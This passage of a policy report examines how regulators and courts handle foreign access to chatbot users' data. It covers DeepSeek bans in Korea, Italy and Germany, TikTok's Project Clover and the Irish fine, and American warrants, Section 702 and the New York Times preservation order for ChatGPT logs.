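The commission told DeepSeek to have the transferred prompts destroyed and to establish a legal basis for its remaining transfers abroad. The app returned to Korean stores on 28 April. Korean users gained a fuller privacy policy, and Volcano stopped receiving their prompts, but DeepSeek's own servers stayed in China. The commission could more easily see where the app sent data than confirm that Volcano had deleted it.

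Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, was mainly concerned about the Chinese state's access to DeepSeek users' data. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German app stores, stop sending Germans' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. She considered sending chats to China unlawful because Chinese authorities had extensive rights to access the data and DeepSeek had not shown that it would have protection there equivalent to the EU's.

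The notice required Apple and Google to decide promptly but did not require them to remove the app, and neither is known to have removed it in response. Kamp's approach still has an advantage over the Italian one, because both companies have offices and large businesses in Europe, which gives regulators leverage over them.

### How a block works and how people get around it

Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores in one country. New users then can't easily install it, and existing users may stop receiving updates. As with Talkie, though, installed copies and the website keep working as long as the company's servers respond. Users can also register a store account in another country or, on Android, install the app from a file.

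In the most effective method, which Luka used, the company's own servers check which country each connection comes from and refuse those from Italy. This blocks the website and installed copies of the app at once, but it depends on the company's cooperation.

If the company won't cooperate, a state can try to block its service through internet providers. When someone opens a site, their device first looks up the site's numerical address in a directory, usually run by the provider. The provider can refuse to give the address, but a user can switch to another directory in their phone's settings within a couple of minutes. The provider can also discard all traffic to the address. This is harder to avoid, but it can also block many unrelated sites that may share the address. In October 2024, Italy's rapid blocking system for pirated football streams cut off part of Google Drive for several hours.

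The data protection authority could not order internet providers to block DeepSeek. Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, explains that Italian law let the state order providers to block sites over copyright and illegal betting, but not over privacy. The authority wrote to an association of smaller providers to point out the breach, but they did not block the service because they had no legal obligation to do so.

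It also hoped for help from AGCOM, the communications regulator, which enforces the Digital Services Act in Italy. AGCOM has since argued that DeepSeek falls under the Act because it works like a search engine. The competition authority disagreed, noting that search in DeepSeek is optional and turned on with a button, and that Google had responded to the same "Ciao, come stai?" with results about a song by Dalida. If the competition authority is right, AGCOM may have no power under the Act over the chatbot, though it could still act on app stores.

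A state can forbid banks and card companies from passing money to a service. This could hurt Replika, which sells subscriptions, but not DeepSeek, whose chat is free. The Italian authority did not try this and addressed its orders only to the companies that run the two services.

A virtual private network (VPN) gets around both the providers' blocks and the company's own by sending the user's traffic through a server in another country. The best evidence of how many people do this comes from spring 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the same authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while searches for VPNs and use of the anonymity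 network Tor both rose.

Programmers are better than most people at getting around blocks, so the general public probably complied more. In an experiment in Beijing, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students free software for reaching blocked foreign websites, and nearly half never used it. People attached to a companion have a stronger motive to get around a block than students offered foreign news. A block would probably keep out most people who were merely curious but not some of the heaviest users, whose stored memories are the most revealing.

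### What the users lose

The Italian order against Replika took effect at once, and in mid-July 2023 Luka was still describing the reopening as a future event. Italian users lost their companions for more than four months, without enough notice to save their conversations. The GDPR still entitled them to ask Luka for a copy. If a company denies that the GDPR applies to it, its users have the same right but little chance of using it.

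Losing an AI companion can cause grief. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied Replika users after Luka removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Many felt that their companion had become someone else, and they mourned the old one. In the same research, users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. Jaime Banks surveyed 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed later that year, whose reactions ranged from indifference to deep grief. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service. People who answer such surveys are likely to be more attached than most users, and a blocked companion may come back, unlike one whose app has closed.

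A regulator could reduce this harm by stopping new sign-ups at once, giving existing adult users a month to download their history, and then requiring the company to delete it. A foreign state could read the memory during that month, but it could already read everything stored before then. Children are a different case, because the Italian authority feared that the conversations themselves would harm them. A downloaded transcript doesn't bring back the companion, since the model stays with the company. DeepSeek is an exception because it publishes its models, which people with suitable hardware can run at home.

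### Who can still reach the old conversations

Blocking a foreign service doesn't change whom the foreign state can order to hand over data. While Replika was blocked in Italy, an American court could still have ordered Luka or Amazon to produce Italian users' chats. DeepSeek told Italy's competition authority that it has no offices outside China, which puts the whole company within reach of Chinese officials but not Italian ones.

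As with a ban on Talkie, a blocked company can still hand over the data it already holds. If the woman who stopped taking her tablets lives in Milan and told DeepSeek about it in 2024, the order did not ensure that her chat would be deleted. The GDPR separately lets regulators order erasure, but the Italian authority did not do so in either case. The authority also could not rely on old chats being deleted automatically. Luka said only that it kept them long enough for the companion to recall them, and in 2025 its policy still gave no definite period.

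Anyone in Italy can check whether a block is working by trying to open the site, but outsiders can't check whether the company has deleted its old records or shown them to an official.

A block is also easy to reverse. The Italian authority suspended its Replika order after less than five months, and DeepSeek's Korean suspension lasted about ten weeks. Courts can also overturn regulators' decisions. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the Italian authority's €15 million fine on OpenAI, almost entirely on one procedural point, according to PPC Land (2026). When a service returns, the company can reconnect users to the memory it kept. The six conditions for Replika's return required Luka to offer deletion to users who asked for it, but Luka could keep everyone else's conversations.

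## TikTok in Europe: storing data locally under a foreign parent

Blocking a foreign service keeps new messages from the company, but users lose the service. Data localisation lets the service continue with its data on local servers, which TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, has tried in Europe at great expense. TikTok is a video app, not a companion, but it holds people's direct messages and inferences about their interests. It is the best-documented test of localisation because Ireland's data protection regulator spent more than three and a half years finding out who in China could open Europeans' data.

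### Project Clover

TikTok used to keep its European users' data in Singapore and the United States. In March 2023 it announced Project Clover, a plan for data centres in Ireland and Norway that it expects to cost €12 billion over ten years. The first, in Dublin, opened that September. TikTok began moving European data into a separate environment, which at first also included servers in the United States.

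Clover also limits what staff elsewhere can see. A request for European data from outside the environment must pass through a security gateway, software that can allow it, refuse it or remove details from the answer. TikTok says that staff in China cannot open "restricted" data such as phone numbers. It pseudonymises some of the rest, replacing whatever identifies a user with a code and keeping the key separately.

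NCC Group, a British security firm that TikTok chose and pays, monitors the gateways, audits the controls and reports incidents. No European law required TikTok to set up Clover. It resembles Project Texas, TikTok's earlier plan for American users' data.

### Who in China could open the data

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2025) describes the arrangements before Clover. In 2021 TikTok's Irish company, which is responsible for users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), listed 26 ByteDance companies in China whose staff might need European data. A year later the list was down to 16.

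An employee had to apply for access to a particular database or application, and permission generally lasted no more than 12 months. The employee then logged in, connected to the company's network and signed in again to the application, and the system kept a log. Staff in China used this access to fix crashes, investigate fraud, test advertising, check moderators' work and develop machine-learning models. They could access data including email addresses, birth dates, direct messages and the interest profiles TikTok had inferred, though TikTok said no employee could see everything about one user.

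Such rules depend on the people who apply them. In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees, including two in China, had obtained journalists' TikTok data while trying to find the source of leaks. Four people lost their jobs. One of the journalists, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times in London, had her account in her cat's name.

### Why reading a screen in Beijing counts as a transfer

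TikTok maintained throughout the inquiry that it stored no European data in China. But the GDPR restricts "transfers" of personal data out of the European Economic Area, without defining the term. Under guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, a transfer takes place when a company subject to the GDPR makes personal data available to a separate company in a country outside the area. This includes remote access, even if the data only appears on a screen.

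TikTok's Irish company controlled European users' data, and the ByteDance companies in China were separate companies working for it. TikTok accepted that the Irish company was therefore transferring data to China whenever an engineer in Beijing opened a user's record.

A transfer requires a separate company, which is why the Italian authority found none in Replika's case, where no European company stood between the users and Luka. TikTok's Irish company gives it a single lead regulator for the whole EU, but also makes it answerable for what engineers in Beijing view. If an employee of the Irish company opened the same record on a business trip to Shanghai, she would not be making a transfer, although Chinese officials could order her to show it to them.

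### How TikTok assessed Chinese law

The European Commission has not recognised China as a country that protects personal data adequately, so TikTok relied on standard contractual clauses. These are EU-approved contract terms in which the recipient promises to protect the data. The ByteDance companies in China also agreed to let the Irish regulator audit them. But these contracts do not bind intelligence agencies. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that a company using the clauses must check whether the destination country's law undermines them, and must stop the transfers if it cannot guarantee protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's.

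TikTok gave the regulator five assessments of Chinese law during the inquiry. In them, it conceded that parts of that law, including the intelligence and counter-espionage laws that also apply to Talkie's owner, fell short of the EU's standard. TikTok argued that these laws did not apply to data on servers abroad.

The argument was that Chinese law treats data on a server in Singapore as subject to Singapore's authority. If an official in Beijing made an employee there retrieve the data from Singapore, China would in effect be acting on Singapore's territory. China forbids foreign authorities to collect evidence on its own territory without permission, and observes the same limit abroad. On this reasoning, its officials would have to ask Singapore for the data.

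Ke Xu, a Chinese law professor whom TikTok consulted, supported this. Some Chinese statutes let the state judge conduct abroad, but in his view none lets it enforce a demand for data there. The law firm Clifford Chance added that, in its experience, Chinese authorities had not compelled anyone in China to disclose data held abroad.

Clifford Chance's experience is limited evidence because China's intelligence law requires secrecy. The legal argument also assumes that Chinese officials accept a limit that American courts rejected when they made the Bank of Nova Scotia hand over records from the Bahamas.

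### Why the assessment failed

The regulator found that the weak point was the engineer's computer in Beijing, which has to hold a copy of a record, if only for a moment, to display it. An official standing beside the engineer would not need access to the servers in Singapore to see the data. TikTok replied that holding this copy was not storage, and cited two dictionaries. But it accepted that the data was being processed in China, and the regulator found that it had not adequately assessed what Chinese law and practice meant for the data during that time.

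The regulator found that TikTok had failed in its responsibility to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" equivalent protection. It did not find that Chinese officials could lawfully demand the data or had ever done so, and TikTok says they have never asked it for European users' data. An Irish court that reviewed the decision in 2026 agreed that a regulator need not study the foreign law itself, because a gap in the company's assessment is enough. Otherwise regulators could hardly apply the rule, since they would have to prove that a foreign state was using powers it exercises in secret.

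On 30 April 2025, the Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for a privacy policy that, until December 2022, did not name China or mention that staff there could open data held elsewhere (Data Protection Commission, 2025). It also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers and to stop processing any European data that remote access had left in China. TikTok had six months to comply. The Italian orders against Replika and DeepSeek did not deal with data already collected in this way.

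### The data that was in China after all

On 19 February 2025 TikTok's Irish company learned that some European data was on servers in China. Two days later the regulator, which did not know this, sent its draft decision to the other European regulators, who had four weeks to object. On 21 March, the day that period ended, TikTok told the regulator it would have to correct or clarify some of its earlier statements. It moved the data to Singapore the same day and deleted the copies in China on 26 March, by its own account. On 9 April it explained what had happened.

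By then the regulator could not easily widen the case, so its decision covers only remote access. It expressed "deep concern" about the inaccurate information, and on 4 July it opened a second inquiry, which it announced six days later in *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited's transfers* (Data Protection Commission, 2025). The regulator does not appear to have published a result yet.

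TikTok said that the problem had affected only limited cases and that Clover's monitoring had brought it to light. If so, Clover deserves some credit for finding something the regulator had missed in more than three years. But the regulator had relied on TikTok's own account of where its data was, and that account was wrong. The service had 159 million monthly users in the EU and was under close official scrutiny, which few companion apps have faced.

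### The court challenge

TikTok appealed. In Ireland, an appeal automatically pauses a data protection fine but not an order to change how a company handles data, as Irish Legal News' *High Court* explains, so TikTok had to ask the court separately to pause the suspension of its data transfers. The Irish Times' *TikTok wins temporary reprieve on suspension of data transfers* (2025) reports TikTok's claim that complying would cost billions of euros and require it to relocate engineers and hire new ones in Europe. Even after TikTok had built data centres in Europe, it depended on engineers in China to run the service.

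In November 2025 the High Court paused the order until it decided TikTok's appeal. It considered the risk to users limited and temporary, whereas TikTok's losses from the order would be almost impossible to calculate. PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal* adds that TikTok might not have been able to recover those losses, because Irish law protects the regulator from lawsuits. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the Supreme Court kept the pause in place in April 2026.

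The same reasoning would not fit an AI companion well. If, while the judges were deliberating, an official copied an entry about a woman who had stopped taking her tablets, the harm would not be temporary.

On 3 June 2026, the High Court upheld both findings against TikTok but cancelled the corrective orders and sent them back to the regulator, according to *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. The regulator had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law. It had also concluded, without giving reasons, that Clover's pseudonymisation and privacy measures did not call for a different approach.

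These errors did not affect the findings because the findings cover only the period up to 17 May 2023, four months before the first Clover data centre opened. The findings show that remote access can defeat the purpose of storing data abroad, but no regulator or court has yet decided whether Clover protects Europeans well enough.

The fine is also unsettled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*, reported that the court had left it standing. But two weeks later Newman (2026), in *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court*, reported that the Irish court had not yet decided the appeal against the fine and that the EU's highest court would give guidance first. In a separate case, TikTok argues that the Irish law the regulator used to impose the fine is unconstitutional.

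Fines of this kind become payable in Ireland only when a court confirms them. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, and that companies have paid barely €20 million of that. According to The Irish Times' *TikTok's Irish arm cuts headcount by 600 as legal provisions rise* (2026), TikTok's Irish company has set aside more than €900 million for legal matters, which would cover this fine and an earlier one of €345 million over children's data.

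At the end of June 2026, the regulator said it would decide "in the coming period" whether to pursue new sanctions, according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026). The regulator does not appear to have announced a new order since. Nineteen months after its decision, staff in China can still open European data, within whatever limits TikTok sets through Clover.

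### What a companion's engineers need to see

Suppose the woman with the tablets lives in Milan and her companion's foreign owner keeps all its European data in Dublin. She complains that the companion has forgotten who Mark is, and an engineer at the company's headquarters opens her profile to see why the software didn't retrieve the entry about him. Engineers will often have to read a companion's memory to fix it, whereas a TikTok engineer fixing a crash may need only the model of the phone.

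Pseudonymisation helps less here than with TikTok's technical data. The company can replace her account name with a code, but her messages still mention Mark, her tablets and her office. Removing such details from free text is unreliable, and removing all of them could make it impossible to find the fault. In guidance from 2021, the European Data Protection Board could not identify any technical safeguard that works when a recipient abroad needs readable data and the recipient's government has excessive powers to access it.

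Administrators and developers matter as much as the engineers who look at the data. Administrators decide who gets access, so one who obeys a foreign order can create an account for someone else. Developers write the updates that run on the Dublin servers, and an update could accidentally or deliberately copy parts of her memory into an error report that goes to headquarters.

Developers could also steer her by changing the model's instructions. A gateway that checks outgoing data would not catch this, because no data leaves Dublin. An outside firm might catch it by reviewing every update and every change to the instructions before the company installed them, but it would need the expertise to recognise a harmful change and the authority to stop it.

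### Which parts of the memory stay local

A company can truthfully say that it stores Europeans' conversations in Europe while parts of them go elsewhere.

| Part of the memory | What a local data centre would normally hold | How it could still leave |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The main copy | Support staff or engineers abroad open them |
| Derived profile | The main copy | Entries travel with the prompt to a model elsewhere |
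| Embeddings for search | The main copy | An outside service that creates them receives the text |
| New messages | A copy of each | The company running the model logs them |
| Safety review samples | The original chats | Reviewers or contractors in other countries read them |
| Training data | The original chats | The company copies them to wherever it trains its models |
| Backups | At least one copy | The company keeps another abroad in case of fire or failure |
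| Error logs | Some of them | Monitoring software sends them to headquarters |

When an app uses another company's model, the prompts are probably the largest leak. Suppose a user sends 50 messages a day and the software adds five memory entries to each. The company running the model would receive 250 entries a day, including repeats. Within days, it could see most of a 32-entry profile, the average size Dash and colleagues found, even without access to the database.

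Sending text abroad as embeddings, which are numerical representations of it, is unsafe because the text can be recovered. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University trained software that exactly recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages (about two dozen words each) from their embeddings. The method needs access to the model that produced the embeddings, which a state could get from the same company.

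A localisation rule for companions would therefore have to cover where the model runs and who can open the data, as well as where the data is stored. Running a large model in Europe costs more than storing text there, but it is feasible, especially for an app that uses an open model. Hiring a European team to maintain the system would be harder for a small company than for TikTok, which told a court that hiring one would cost it billions.

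### What local storage changes

The parent company remains subject to its own state's orders even when data is stored locally. Local storage also lets the state that hosts the servers demand data. Irish police, for example, can take a warrant to a data centre in Dublin. But it gives the users' regulator a company it can act against. The Irish regulator could question TikTok's Irish company, make it correct its privacy policy and fine it, whereas DeepSeek told Italy that European law did not apply.

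Localisation mainly reduces the number of people who could comply with a foreign order. If the data were in Shanghai, anyone with control of the servers could copy it, whereas if it is in Dublin behind a gateway, an official needs an employee who has current permission or can change its access rules. If the gateway also limits how many records each person opens, an engineer can't easily copy ten million profiles. That limit does little to protect a single target, such as a diplomat who confides in a companion, because an official needs only one record.

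Outside auditors have a better chance of detecting misuse when all access from abroad passes through a few gateways, because they can compare each log entry with the reason given for it. They would notice an engineer who opened a thousand profiles to fix one fault. But if an engineer had a genuine reason to open a profile and then photographed the screen for an official, the log entry would look ordinary. Auditors can also check only the routes they know about, and for a time TikTok itself did not know that it had European data in China.

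The parent company can undo most of this because TikTok adopted Clover voluntarily. TikTok could loosen the gateway's rules, end its contract with NCC Group or move the data. In 2023 it added Malaysia to the countries where it kept European data and updated its privacy policy to match. A regulator can make such promises binding by order, but the Irish regulator's orders against TikTok were on hold for most of the time before the court cancelled them.

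## ChatGPT: the world's chats under American orders

The Irish inquiry into TikTok concerned Chinese access, but most people who confide in a leading AI assistant are dealing with an American company. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). That is more than twice the population of the United States, so most users live in other countries and are subject to American jurisdiction as foreigners.

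American officials have two main legal ways to get a foreigner's chats from OpenAI. Police and prosecutors can use a warrant, and intelligence agencies can use Section 702, a surveillance law that covers only foreigners abroad. But the largest known demand for ChatGPT conversations came from newspapers in a copyright case.

### How an American warrant reaches data abroad

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets out what American authorities must show to get a user's data from an online service. To read someone's messages, an investigator normally needs a warrant, which a judge signs after finding probable cause that the account contains evidence of a crime. The investigator sends the warrant to the company, which copies the account and hands it over. The standard is the same whatever the user's nationality.

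The Act did not make clear whether a warrant covered servers abroad. In 2013 a judge in New York issued one for a Microsoft customer's emails, which were stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to produce them, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the Act did not reach them. The case was before the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018. The new law requires a provider to hand over data in its possession, custody or control, whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Under the same test, the Bank of Nova Scotia had to produce its Bahamian records.

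The two Acts cover companies that carry messages for the public or store and process its data, which probably includes OpenAI. If a court decided they didn't cover OpenAI, prosecutors could still use ordinary warrants and subpoenas, and the same test would apply. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent for the content of chats, and a subpoena or court order for details such as a name. In 2025 Forbes reported on a warrant obtained by investigators looking for the operator of a child abuse site. The suspect had told an undercover agent about two of his ChatGPT prompts, and the warrant ordered OpenAI to identify the account that sent them.

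Investigators can also ask OpenAI, without a judge's approval, to preserve an account for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant. If a user deletes her chats after such a request, they remain in the preserved copy.

A company can object that a warrant would make it break another country's law. The CLOUD Act lets a judge cancel a warrant on this ground if the user is neither American nor resident in the United States, but only if the other country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements in force. Elsewhere a company must rely on the older doctrine of comity, under which a judge weighs the two countries' interests, as the court did before ruling against the Bank of Nova Scotia. The GDPR does not recognise a foreign court's order for personal data unless it is based on an international agreement, so OpenAI could have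 to break either American or European law.

The agreements also let the partner countries send orders directly to American companies, as long as the orders do not target Americans. British police can therefore ask OpenAI for a Londoner's chats without an American judge reviewing the request.

People in the European Economic Area and Switzerland get ChatGPT from OpenAI Ireland. Under OpenAI's policy, police from other countries must request the Irish company's data through diplomatic channels or a legal assistance treaty. But an American judge could order the American company to produce the same records if it controls them. OpenAI could argue, at least in California, that only the Irish company has a legal right to Europeans' chats. That argument would be weak if the American company runs the systems or has a contractual right to the data.

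### How Section 702 differs

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the kinds of foreign intelligence they want, such as information on terrorism or foreign governments. A court that meets in secret reviews the certifications and the rules for choosing targets and handling the results, but it does not approve individual targets. An analyst can pick any non-American who appears to be abroad and is likely to have, receive or communicate relevant information. The government then directs a company to supply that person's communications and to keep the demand secret.

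American agencies use the law to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). The targets need not be suspected criminals, because foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign country that is relevant to American foreign policy. Suppose the woman with the tablets lives in São Paulo, and Mark works for Brazil's foreign ministry. If an analyst thought she was likely to discuss his work, an agency could lawfully target her chats. If she were American, the agency would need a court order naming her, based on probable cause that she was an agent of a foreign power.

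Non-Americans abroad have weaker protection partly because of how the Supreme Court reads the Constitution. In 1990 it held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Section 702 itself bars agencies from targeting Americans anywhere, or anyone inside the United States.

Europeans have had slightly more protection than Brazilians or Indians since 2022, when President Biden signed an executive order to replace the transatlantic data agreement that the EU's highest court had struck down. The order required intelligence agencies to collect only what was necessary and proportionate, and it set up the Data Protection Review Court to review complaints from approved countries. Complainants do not learn whether an agency collected their data. In 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a French legislator's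 challenge to the arrangement, and he appealed. A future president could revoke the order without asking Congress.

Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, but collection has continued because the special court's existing orders remain valid until 17 March 2027, and companies must comply with them until then (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). According to McDaniel, some legislators feared that companies would challenge the law in court during the lapse and stop handing over data, though people on all sides of the debate expected such challenges to fail.

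Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewing it without major reforms, and privacy campaigners have long wanted a warrant requirement. That requirement would protect Americans whose messages the agencies collect along with a foreigner's, so it would not help the woman in São Paulo.

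If the law expires, agencies could still seek court orders against individual foreigners and intercept communications abroad under presidential authority. The CLOUD Act has no expiry date.

### The newspapers that asked for the chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build their AI systems, and other publishers later joined it. In May 2024 the publishers asked for chat logs that might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. They then objected that OpenAI was still deleting chats when users asked it to, and argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

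On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI argued in its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that the order ignored the privacy decisions of hundreds of millions of users. Wang declined to reconsider the order, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, left it in place.

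According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and developers who sent text to OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It exempted the Enterprise and Edu versions, which large organisations and universities buy, and developers with a zero-retention agreement, whose data OpenAI did not keep. A companion app built on OpenAI's model would have fallen under the order unless its maker had such an agreement, even if its users had never heard of the lawsuit.

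Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user, tried to join the case to protect his deleted chats. Wang denied his request and rejected his comparison of the order to a mass surveillance programme, because the order required a private company to keep data for a lawsuit, not to disclose it.

The two sides agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep new chats as of 26 September 2025, and the court approved this on 9 October. Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) made OpenAI keep the chats it had already set aside, except for those from requests originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The exemption depended on where the request came from, so it did not cover a deleted chat that a Lyon resident had sent from Bangkok. Before this exemption, the preservation order had overridden Europeans'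 deletions for more than four months. When asked whether this broke the GDPR, OpenAI had said it had to comply with the order. The publishers also got continued preservation for selected accounts, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read the logs. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's (2025) objection to the later order. OpenAI offered up to 20 million, and the publishers asked for 120 million before accepting the smaller figure. That sample was a random selection of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI exempted business, education and API customers but listed no country as exempt.

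OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' articles. The publishers themselves estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of conversations would qualify, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. In October they demanded the whole sample, and on 10 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it in de-identified form. She cited a copyright case in which Anthropic had to produce a sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the judge in that case had never weighed users' privacy.

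Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports. He agreed that conversations without any copied news could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. He found that users' privacy was sufficiently protected because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI holds, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order kept the material confidential. OpenAI had relied on an earlier ruling that protected wiretapped phone calls. Stein found that case different because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, as everyone who talks to an AI companion does. His ruling called Wang's decisions "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

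Only the publishers' outside lawyers and their technical consultants may read the logs. OpenAI removes names, passwords and similar details from each conversation, but what users describe can still identify them. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names, and two New York Times reporters traced one set to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. The ChatGPT sample is safer than AOL's data because it is confidential and because randomly selected conversations are less likely to include many by one person.

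Even so, it probably contains many intimate conversations. The economists Aaron Chatterji, David Deming and colleagues, working with OpenAI's data, classed 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages as about relationships and personal reflection. If the same share applied to conversations, the sample would contain around 380,000 of them. American law protects what people tell a lawyer or a therapist from most court demands, but courts have not recognised a similar privilege for what people tell an AI companion.

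In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the publishers were still waiting for a decision on the main copyright claims.

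To get these logs, the publishers needed only a lawsuit and a judge who found them relevant. No government asked for the logs, and nobody accused the people who wrote them of anything. A company that keeps intimate conversations can therefore lose control of them in a dispute about something else. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy would collect less data and keep it no longer than it needed to.

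### How often governments ask

OpenAI publishes the number of requests it receives from governments, though it does not divide them by country.

| Period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The 2024 figures come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, the 2025 figures from a later edition, and the newest from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Requests for content rose elevenfold in 18 months, from a very low base. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests, covering 84 accounts. The 20 million conversations in the copyright case involved far more people, though without their names.

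The table excludes secret national security demands, including those under Section 702. American law lets companies report these only in broad ranges, and OpenAI reported 0–249 requests affecting 0–249 accounts for the second half of 2025. The range doesn't show whether OpenAI has ever received a Section 702 directive, but it suggests that intelligence agencies were not collecting ChatGPT accounts from the company in bulk. It would not include orders to other firms that hold copies of the data, such as cloud hosts.

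### European storage and European owners

Governments and companies outside the United States often try to avoid American orders by keeping data on local servers. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data held by Microsoft would never go to the American government without the French authorities' agreement. Microsoft had already finished a large project to store and process its European business customers' data in Europe, but Carniaux said he could not give that guarantee, though no such transfer had ever happened. OpenAI is in the same legal position.

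In February 2025, OpenAI began offering businesses, universities and developers storage in Europe. It promised that their content would stay there "at rest", meaning while stored, but did not promise that OpenAI, an American company, would be unable to obtain it. People who confide in ChatGPT on personal accounts could not choose this option.

A European owner helps more, because American police can't simply send a warrant to a company with no American business. But many European services have offices or customers abroad, which can expose them to foreign orders. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order for the French cloud host OVH to produce subscriber and account data linked to IP addresses on its servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVH has a Canadian subsidiary, but the order went to the French parent. French officials warned OVH that complying directly would break a French law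 against giving evidence to foreign authorities outside treaty channels, which carries fines and up to six months in prison. In September 2025 an Ontario judge refused to cancel the order, reasoning that OVH did business in Canada and so had a virtual presence there. OVH asked a higher court to review the decision.

The Canadian police wanted account data rather than customers' files, and OVH could point them to a treaty between the two countries. But the judge's reasoning would also apply to a French-owned AI companion that runs on French servers and has a few thousand Canadian subscribers. American law can also reach a European companion less visibly, through the company that supplies its model. If an app in Berlin sends each message to an OpenAI model, OpenAI normally keeps the text for up to 30 days, and an American warrant can reach it there.

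### Whether a company or a user can fight an order

Defenders of the American system reply that officials need a warrant or a statute, and that companies can challenge both in independent courts. The record supports them on warrants. Microsoft fought the Dublin warrant for more than four years, and OpenAI helped reduce the publishers' demand from 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million. MiniMax has no comparable court in China.

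The reply is weaker when the order is secret. OpenAI promises to tell users before it discloses their data to a government, unless the law forbids it or there are exceptional circumstances such as danger to someone. Many judges have forbidden companies to notify users. When Microsoft sued over this practice in 2016, it said it had received nearly 2,600 secrecy orders in 18 months, about two-thirds of them with no end date. The Justice Department then told prosecutors to seek orders of a year or less in most cases. Once an order expires, OpenAI's policy is to tell the user, who can then complain, though the authorities already have her chats.

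Section 702 lets companies challenge directives before the secret court. Yahoo challenged orders under a predecessor law in 2007 and lost the next year, after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The public did not learn of Yahoo's role until 2013. Users can hardly bring a challenge themselves. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a case by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications, as any interception would have been secret.

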